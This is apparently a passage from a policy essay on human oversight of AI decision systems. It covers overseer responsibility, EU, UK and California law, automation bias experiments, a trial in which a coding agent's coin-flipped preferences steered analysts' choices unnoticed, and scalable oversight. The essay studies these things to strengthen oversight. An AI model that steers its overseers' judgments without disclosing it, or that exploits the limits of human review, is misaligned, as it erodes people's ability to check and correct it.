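Sterz and colleagues also claim that a person is morally responsible for something exactly when she has power, knowledge and self-control. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The reviewer who wanted her bonus had the power, knowledge and self-control to save the man's benefit, so she is responsible for the result, but her intentions made her ineffective as an overseer. The reviewer whose rejections had no effect is not responsible, even if her name is on the decision, because she lacked power.

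By this definition, a reviewer who comes to work drunk isn't responsible for missing a mistake, because she lacks self-control, and neither is one who never opened the manual, because she lacks knowledge. That seems wrong. Philosophers usually reply by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. When the reviewer decided to drink, or to skip the manual, she had the power, knowledge and self-control to do otherwise. I think this rescues the claim, but it means that anyone investigating a mistake has to look further back than the moment she approved it. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account as a legal definition, since the law defines responsibility differently in different fields.

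A more practical problem is that the conditions are vague. An overseer has "sufficient" knowledge if she knows enough to reduce the risk, and an organisation often can't tell whether she does until it tests her. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because different jobs require different things, but it means the four conditions can't replace a test with seeded errors. They are probably most useful after one. If a reviewer catches only 30% of the seeded errors, her employer can go through the conditions to work out why.

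### Writing the job description

Competence is not one of the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues leave it out because being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. But an employer has to advertise for a person with particular knowledge, so it helps to say what that knowledge is. For someone who reviews decisions to end benefits, it might look like this:

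| What she must know | Example | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Which kinds of absence abroad end a claim | Hire for it |
| This system's known failures | It confuses people who share a name | Train her, and again after each update |
| The case, beyond what the system shows | The claimant's letters, and his explanation on the phone | Give her the file, a phone and enough time |
| The rights at stake | He can ask for reasons and challenge the decision | Train her in the basics, with a lawyer for hard cases |

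Knowledge of the subject takes years to build, so an employer mostly has to hire for it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of doctors, who are better at noticing a wrong diagnosis if they have a lot of experience with the disease. This fits the experiments in which people who were good at identifying birds also made good use of an AI's advice about them. Someone who only supervises will gradually lose the skill, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, so an overseer should probably keep handling some cases alone from start to finish.

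An overseer can know the subject well without knowing how a particular product fails. An excellent radiologist, for example, has no reason to expect that the hospital's new software mistakes calcium deposits for blood. Such failures can be quick to teach if somebody has already found them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later, but also concede that the benefits of training have been inconsistent overall. An organisation's records of past overrides are likely to be better teaching material than a general course on AI.

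An employer can neither teach nor hire for knowledge of the case, which depends on what the overseer can look up and whom she can call. Her best reason to override a system is a specific fact that the system did not have, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. She will rarely find such a fact if her screen shows only the system's summary. A deployer with a limited budget might therefore do better to spend it on giving her access to the full file than on more training.

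An overseer needs to know enough about rights to recognise when to ask a lawyer, because an output can be accurate and still harmful. Hiring software may correctly record that an applicant spent ten months away from work and mark her down for it. If she was on maternity leave, counting the absence against her may be illegal, and a reviewer who checks only whether the record is accurate will miss the problem.

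An employer also has to hire for character. Sterz and colleagues expect conscientious people, who are self-disciplined and orderly, to be better at staying attentive and keeping themselves informed. Training can help an overseer notice that her attention is slipping, but it can't make a dull job interesting, so the employer also has to vary her work and let her find out how her decisions turned out.

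### Whether one person can do it all

An experienced caseworker in a benefits office could plausibly have all four kinds of knowledge. She knows the rules and can read the file, and a few days of training might cover the software and the basic rights. A radiologist probably can't have all four, because she sees too few of the software's mistakes to notice a pattern. She has to rely on whoever reviews results across the hospital.

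Sharing the work has a danger of its own. Imagine a caseworker who knows that the man in the example never left the country, while only a manager in another city can stop the software from ending his benefit. The manager has never heard of him. One of them has the knowledge and the other has the power, so neither can prevent the harm alone. On the definition that Sterz and colleagues give, neither is an effective overseer and neither is morally responsible. (The definition lets several people share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions. It doesn't cover a group that meets them only jointly, though Sterz and colleagues say that it could be adapted.)

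A caseworker usually needs either the authority to stop a decision herself or a quick way to reach a manager who will act on what she says. Colleagues can supply the rest, such as legal advice or a list of the software's known failures, as long as she knows when to ask.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Article 14(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

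1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

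Sterz and colleagues find that these rules cover much the same ground as their own conditions. Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of knowledge, and being able to override or stop it requires power and self-control. The rules barely cover overseers' intentions, because the law deals with what people do, although the Act's large fines give companies a reason to want good oversight. Regulators could go further by examining overseers' incentives, such as a bonus for every case closed.

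They also criticise Article 14(4) as a loose collection of items. It is very specific about a stop button but vague about understanding the system's limits. It names automation bias but leaves out the many other ways people misjudge things. It also requires overseers to understand the output without mentioning the input, so if the software uses a three-year-old address, a reviewer may interpret its conclusion perfectly and never realise that it is about the wrong household. The word "competence" in Article 26(2) could be read broadly enough to fill such gaps, but that will depend on courts and technical standards.

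A more general duty, in Article 4 of the AI Act, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers of any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The Digital Omnibus softened that duty in 2026. Until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, the Act puts little pressure on an employer to train an untrained person it has put in charge of CV screening software.

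### When a person counts as involved

Under data protection law, an overseer's abilities help determine whether she was meaningfully involved in a decision. If she wasn't, the person affected by the decision may have extra rights.

The EU's main guidance on what an overseer needs dates from 2018, when the data protection authorities explained how they read the GDPR. They said that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

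California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test for tools that make or largely replace human decisions. Businesses have to follow it from January 2027. Under the test, a human is involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the tool's output, reviews and analyses that output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

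The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, but gives little detail on what counts as "meaningful". While Parliament was debating the bill, the government argued for letting a minister define the term later through regulations. Lord Clement-Jones (2025), an opposition peer, objected that this would give Parliament too little scrutiny of a significant policy choice. He also wanted to extend the rules to "predominantly" automated decisions, which would have made the exact definition of "meaningful" less important.

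*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thought that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's report is not law, and the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

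| Test | What she must know | What she must be able to change | What she must do in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | The output, and whether the system keeps running | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Enough to be competent, with training | Whatever her authority covers | Not specified |
| EU data protection guidance | Enough to be competent | The decision | Consider all the relevant data |
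| California | How to interpret and use the output | The decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information |
| UK human rights committee | Enough to reach an objective view | Crick would add power to act in time | Reach a view of her own |

The tests differ most in the last column. The AI Act's tests cover what an overseer is able to do, so a deployer could satisfy them with a well-trained person who has stopped reading the files. California's test also covers what the overseer does when reviewing a decision. It is easier to check too, since an employer's records may show whether she opened anything besides the system's recommendation. California's test is probably the best one in the table for a deployer to adopt, even where the law doesn't require it. But it doesn't cover knowledge of the system's typical failures, so a deployer should take that requirement from the AI Act.

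### The duty to inquire

In the UK, a token reviewer could leave people worse off than no reviewer. When a significant decision about someone is solely automated, Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives them the right to get information about the decision, put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved. The person affected can't easily tell whether the official who signed the letter considered the decision, so a council may be able to withhold these rights by overstating what its reviewers do.

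In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that an older rule can fill part of this gap. (A different Huq proposed a right to a machine decision.) The rule comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left very little time to choose their pupils. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the old one.

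The order was unlawful. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, explained that a minister has to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew that the teachers might refuse to help, but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

Samiul Huq applies this to officials who act on an AI system's recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it has to find out. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson similarly says that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key data came from or how good the data are.

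How much this would help depends on how strictly courts apply it. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said that deciding what to look into is mainly up to the authority. A judge will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because once an official relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

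That reply seems right for the worst cases. A council that ended people's benefits on a system's advice without asking how often it was wrong would likely fail both standards. But a council that had read the vendor's accuracy figures, from tests on a different population, might well meet the existing standard and would be more likely to fail Craig's. Under either standard, the duty falls on the public authority, so it makes sense to investigate the system once and give every reviewer the results. The argument doesn't extend to private companies, which this part of the law generally doesn't cover.

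### When the system is better than its overseer

These tests assume that a competent person can tell when the system is wrong. What counts as competence is less clear if the system is better at the task than she is. She may still be able to catch its errors if checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, software might search 10,000 files and report that one claimant's wages went over the limit in March. A reviewer can confirm that from one payslip, even though she could never have searched all the files herself.

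Confirming that something is absent is usually harder than confirming that it is present. A radiologist can check a marked bleed by looking at one spot, but she has to read the whole scan to confirm that it is clear. An overseer may therefore be able to check a system's positive findings but lack the time or skill to check its negative ones. A deployer can make some checks easier by requiring the system to point to its evidence, but the system can still omit relevant evidence, for example by citing a genuine payslip and leaving out the letter that explains it.

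Very long outputs are another problem. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of complicated code. If people can't follow the code, it's very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended. Scalable oversight is the research field that works on this. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the field's problem as how to reward the behaviour people want from an AI system even when they can't efficiently judge that behaviour themselves.

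### Judging work that has no answer key

Outputs are hardest to check when experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this with proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal separately. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

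At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues looked only at judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. It was 49% for all judgments made after discussion, and 59% for strongly confident judgments made before discussion. The 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so it is fairly uncertain, but it suggests that talking to a colleague helps people work out which of their opinions deserve confidence.

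In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More care or better information might settle those. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and another 21% from differences in how much weight the researchers gave to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success. Training would not remove these differences, so if a single expert overrides a system on a question like this, that is weak evidence that the system was wrong.

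Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. AI does much better at safety research when success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, all measurable with public tests, and the agents' best methods significantly reduced them. An overseer of such agents may therefore contribute more by choosing their projects than by checking their results.

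The test counts a model as right when it agrees with a researcher, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would also score low. The low scores show only that these models judge proposals differently from experts. To find out who judges them better, someone would have to carry out the proposed research and see which projects succeeded.

The study also suggests that an overseer who can't judge an answer directly can ask the same question in a different way. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models' estimates of which was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. A benefits reviewer could similarly reorder the documents in a file and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, she knows not to rely on it, even if she doesn't know the right answer, though a recommendation that stays the same can still be wrong.

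An overseer can also correct for a known weakness in the models. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When Baig and colleagues hid that question, accuracy on the affected pairs rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is unreliable. Still, someone who knew about the weakness could have improved the results without being a better judge of research than the models.

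If her checks don't settle whether an output is acceptable, an overseer must be able to say that she can't tell. Many review screens offer only "approve" and "reject", so a reviewer who doesn't understand an output has to guess, and approving it is usually easier. A third button could send the case to a colleague who hasn't seen her opinion and hold the decision until they have talked. An employer should expect good reviewers to use that button fairly often on the hardest cases, and should be suspicious of one who never does.

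## Keeping the overseer's judgment independent

An overseer who knows the subject, has the full file and can stop a decision can still adopt the system's answer without noticing. Her review is useful only if she could have reached a different answer. Experiments with physicians, data analysts and radiologists show how easily trained people stop judging independently, and that forming an opinion before seeing the system's answer doesn't reliably prevent this.

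### Why competent people defer

Deferring to an AI system is often sensible. Suppose a physician classifies heart sounds correctly 75% of the time, an AI system does so 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 89% of the time, so deferring is usually the better choice. But once the physician expects to defer, there seems little point in listening closely to the recording, and she stops looking for evidence that the AI is wrong. This automation bias leads people to follow wrong recommendations and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

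In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but still misrated more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats simulated readings like these as a signal to investigate, not as proof of what happens in a clinic.

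Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The typical guess was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question. An AI system's answer is usually relevant, which makes it harder to set aside.

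An overseer may also lose confidence in herself before she loses trust in the system. When a system with a reputation for accuracy keeps contradicting them, many conscientious people will suspect that they aren't very good at the task before they suspect that the system has broken.

### Physicians with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system fails during use. They recruited 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, in four sets of ten, and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system.

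The researchers told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand so that 90% were correct in the first set of recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last set they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they judged, while the other half judged first, then saw the answer and could change their minds.

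Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last set was wrong, so participants accepted wrong answers 42% of the time. In the first set, when the AI was working well, they were less accurate than it was, so they overrode at least about a tenth of its correct answers.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. In the last set, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so some people must have judged the heart sound correctly and then abandoned their answer when the AI disagreed.

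Schlicker and colleagues found a possible reason in the participants' ratings of their own confidence. Among those who judged first, confidence in the unaided answers had clearly dropped by the third set, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the system did not clearly drop until the fourth set, and then only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, just 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The researchers tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own hearing instead of the AI.

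The experiment has limits. Participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The sets always came in the same order, so tiredness might have affected the results, though the steady accuracy of the unaided answers makes this less likely. The mismatched pictures in the last set make it hard to tell what caused that set's result. But a real fault would often be subtler than this one, and a busy ward has more distractions than a quiet room with headphones.

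### Analysts and a coin flip

The heart-sound experiment had a right answer, but much expert work consists of choices that don't, such as what to measure or which method to use. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert decides what matters.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, tested the assumption in a randomised trial. Fifty professional analysts used the coding agent Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It would be worth extending if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not said how to measure productivity. Each analyst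 had to make four choices along the way:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost;
- look at how farms changed after joining, or compare them with other farms and adjust for differences;
- estimate the effect on the farms that joined, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to bigger producers.

A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. A secret coin flip for each choice determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

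The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. So unless many analysts deliberately went against the agent, roughly seven in ten choices would have been different if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, gives details that suggest anchoring. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed them.

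Few of the analysts seem to have realised how much the agent had influenced them. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Reviewers whose employer asks whether they form their own views will probably say yes, even if AI has influenced them.

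The board thought it was getting an analyst's judgment, but on these four questions it mostly got the result of a coin flip. That is a problem even though nothing went wrong in any single choice. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and an analyst who knew little about farming may have had no reason to prefer the other one. Outside an experiment, the agent's preferences aren't random. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran an agent without instructions to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two reviewers who are supposed to check each other could therefore agree just because they both used the same model.

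The influence on the final recommendation was harder to establish. The agent's preference between extending and ending the service shifted that choice by 17 percentage points, which might be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). However, the coin-assigned preferences for the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but its result makes sense given how far each choice moved the estimate. It suggests that a reviewer who looks only at the final recommendation may be checking after the important decisions have been made.

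A benefits office could easily have this problem. Suppose its software can either average a man's irregular wages over a year or count them month by month. The rules allow both methods, but only one ends his benefit. A caseworker who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. Seeded errors wouldn't reveal her deference to the software either, because neither method is an error.

The trial used one task with invented data, and nearly a third of the analysts had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is so large that these limitations probably don't explain it. However, an agent that isn't instructed to take a side may argue less forcefully.

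### The analysts who did without AI

The same study seems to give a strong reason to use the agent anyway. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The typical analyst took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

But these analysts chose to work without AI. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that they were 11 of the 61 people the researchers recruited. They may have differed from the other 50 in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools, any of which could have affected the quality of their work. The group is also small, so six flawed analyses out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The trial randomized only the agent's preferences, so it can show that those preferences changed people's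 choices, but not that the agent prevented mistakes.

It may well have done so. An agent can catch coding errors while also steering the analysis, and a deployer would like it to do only the first.

### Forming a view first

The most popular remedy is to make the overseer commit to a judgment before she sees the system's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it forces her to think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce excessive reliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the technique would work in the heart-sound experiment, but it failed.

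Anthropic's trial gives the idea slightly more support. When analysts had taken a side and the agent opposed them, 40% kept their position, whereas only 14% of all decisions went against the agent. The analysts who took a side may simply have known more, so this doesn't show that having a view protected them. Most of them still abandoned their view when the agent disagreed, so having one doesn't guarantee independent judgment.

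It might help if the overseer commits to a specific reason before seeing the AI's answer. Participants in the heart-sound experiment only had to choose "normal" or "abnormal" and rate their confidence, so they had little to weigh against the AI's answer a moment later. A caseworker who has written "the passport number on the travel record isn't his" has something specific to defend. Neither experiment tested this, but writing down a reason takes only one line of typing and fits the earlier rule that a good override rests on a checkable fact.

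A better reason to record first judgments is that they can show when a system has broken. The physician who is right 75% of the time should disagree in about 27% of cases with a system that is 96% accurate. If the system starts getting everything wrong, she will disagree with it whenever she is right, which is 75% of the time. She can learn little from a single disagreement about which of them is at fault. But if the system were working properly, the chance of eight disagreements in ten cases would be less than one in a thousand.

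She may not notice this, as most of the participants didn't, and she may blame herself if she does. The hospital can count her disagreements with the AI for her, but it needs the answers she gave before seeing the AI's. Her final answers will understate the disagreement if she keeps deferring to the AI. If several physicians start to disagree with the system more often in the same week, the problem is more likely to be in the system than in all of them.

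### Showing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent influenced people by arguing for only one option. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. They suggest that agents should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

Their trial didn't test either suggestion. The reasoning behind them is plausible, since so many analysts never heard the other side, but testing them would require comparing agents that argue for one option with agents that argue for both. Even a balanced agent has to put one argument first, so a careful designer would randomize the order.

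An overseer can also ask for the opposing case. KIberblick recommends noting which way one leans before writing the prompt, and recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which a person examined. Turner thinks a standing instruction file could make the agent point out each judgment call and explain why the analyst might decide differently. A standing instruction seems more reliable than intending to ask, since people often didn't ask.

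The method suits choices between defensible options. It could do harm when the evidence plainly favors one answer, because two well-written arguments can make a clear case look doubtful. For a radiologist, the equivalent is to see the features of the image that count against the software's conclusion, rather than to read an eloquent argument that an obvious bleed is something else.

### Warnings of uncertainty

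An AI system could also display its uncertainty, as Schlicker and colleagues recommend, so that the overseer knows where to look more carefully.

This works only if people respond to the warnings correctly. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average, the predictions did not improve their work, partly because the radiologists often overrode the tool when its confidence was high, which is when they had the most to gain from following it.

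Sánchez cites a similar result for chatbots. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access kept their judgment independent, in a sense, but they did so by ignoring good advice. An overseer needs to be able to tell good advice from bad.

A warning also has to come from something that still works when the system fails. A system's estimate of its own uncertainty normally comes from the same model and the same input as its answer. If a faulty microphone distorts every heart sound, the model may classify the distorted sounds with high confidence. Separate checks avoid this. For example, a simple program could test whether a recording is too noisy to use, or whether the share of patients the system labels abnormal has suddenly changed. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals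 and developers are better placed than individual physicians to run the second kind of check, because they see far more cases.

The accuracy figure people hear at the start can also warn or reassure them. Telling physicians that the AI was 96% accurate may have done harm once that was no longer true. A hospital could replace the developer's figure with the system's recent accuracy on its own patients, and show no figure if it hasn't measured that.

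### Training and experience

Training courses that warn people about automation bias are cheap, which may be why they are so common, but there is little evidence that they work. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. A certificate from such a course is therefore poor evidence of independent judgment, though the training may still help, since untrained physicians might have done even worse.

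Expertise in the subject helps more, though not in every case. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who completed a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, though they finished less of the test as a result. In the mammography experiment, experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did.

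Experience made no detectable difference with the heart sounds, however, and IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably protected the analysts in Anthropic's trial. Expertise may have been of little help in that trial because neither option was a mistake. Statistical expertise helps an analyst spot a bad method, but it doesn't tell her what a farming cooperative ought to mean by productivity.

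Ma and colleagues found that the people who checked the agent's work got less done, so an employer who rewards completed tasks will favour the ones who didn't check.

### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

All of these remedies let the overseer see the AI's answer and then try to limit its effect on her. The tiebreaker procedure mentioned earlier keeps the answer from her. She and the AI judge separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, settles any disagreement.

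Berger and colleagues found that, in all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It also did better than advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved fake hotel reviews, which people on their own could identify only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker was little better than guessing and couldn't help much.

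Somewhat surprisingly, the procedure gains accuracy because the final decision follows the AI more often when people don't see its advice. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw the AI's advice switched to it. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, much less often than people who saw the advice. The procedure therefore helps when the AI is usually right, but is less useful for guarding against a bad system.

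A little algebra shows how good the people have to be. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *p* the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all their mistakes are independent. The procedure corrects a wrong AI answer only if both people are right, which has probability *h*². It spoils a right one only if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)². By the override test, it therefore beats the AI alone if

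(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *p* / (1 − *p*)

People who are right 75% of the time improve on an AI that is up to 90% accurate, and those who are right 90% of the time improve on one that is up to almost 99% accurate. In practice the limits are lower, because people and AI systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

By the same formula, if the AI were always wrong, the final answer would be right only when both people were, which is 56% of the time if each is 75% accurate. That is no better than the physicians did on the last set of heart sounds. But the share of cases needing a tiebreaker would rise from about 27% to 75%, and a hospital would notice that quickly, if only because it would not have enough people to break the ties.

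It matters a great deal who breaks the ties. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people into three groups by how well they did without AI. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the first person the AI's advice:

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
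| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

An organisation with only a few very good people should therefore have less experienced colleagues give the first judgment and use its best people to settle disagreements. A hospital might have trainees and the software each read the scans, and call a senior radiologist when they disagree. This also gives the trainees practice, because they have to read every scan themselves.

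The main weakness is that nobody looks again when the first person and the AI make the same mistake. The second person's workload rises with the number of disagreements. The procedure also needs a question with a few clear answers. Two people and an agent who each write a 40-page report will never agree exactly, though they could still vote separately on the main choices, such as how the cooperative should measure productivity.

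### How skill fades

All of these arrangements depend on the overseer having good judgment of her own, which she may lose if she rarely works without the system.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths live on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Poland that had introduced such software, and looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the clinics introduced the software, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5.

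As Sánchez points out, this was a before-and-after comparison. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day, could have contributed. The study also can't separate lost skill from lost attention. A doctor used to having growths marked for her may search less carefully when the marks are missing, although she could still find the growths if she tried. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so lost attention may explain much of the decline.

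The software improves detection while it is on. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If a clinic gains about 9 points with the software on and loses 6 with it off, it will find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses the software in more than about 40% of examinations. These figures come from different clinics, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the risk of fading skill isn't a good reason for a clinic to refuse the software.

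Loss of skill is a good reason to worry about oversight, because a doctor needs to be able to find adenomas to notice that the software has missed one. The loss therefore matters even in a clinic that never turns the software off. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same point about AI agents, arguing that oversight degrades the overseer. If they are right, the process may reinforce itself, because someone who delegates most of her work gets less practice, finds it harder to do or check the work herself, and so has more reason to delegate.

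The evidence for this in people who supervise agents is still indirect. *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?* (Dobler, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which developers with AI help understood their code 17% less well than those without it. The study concerns skills that people never picked up, which may turn out to be a bigger problem than skills they lose. Someone who has used agents since her first week may never have had the skills that an experienced programmer could lose by supervising them. In medicine, Sánchez concludes that the studies so far don't establish how large such effects are or how long they last.

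### Practising without the machine

The natural remedy is to have overseers do some of the work unaided. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. Berger and colleagues mention studies of learning in which people benefited from using AI only some of the time, or from attempting a solution before consulting it. Schlicker and colleagues think that judging before consulting the AI might preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. Nobody seems to know yet how much practice is enough.

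A radiologist can practice reading scans without the software's help and without putting patients at risk. The hospital could hide the software's marks on one scan in ten until she has recorded her own reading, then reveal them before the report goes out. She would learn straight away where she and the software differ, and the hospital would learn how accurate she is alone. The hospital should choose the scans at random, because radiologists who choose their own may pick easy ones or put off the practice on busy days.

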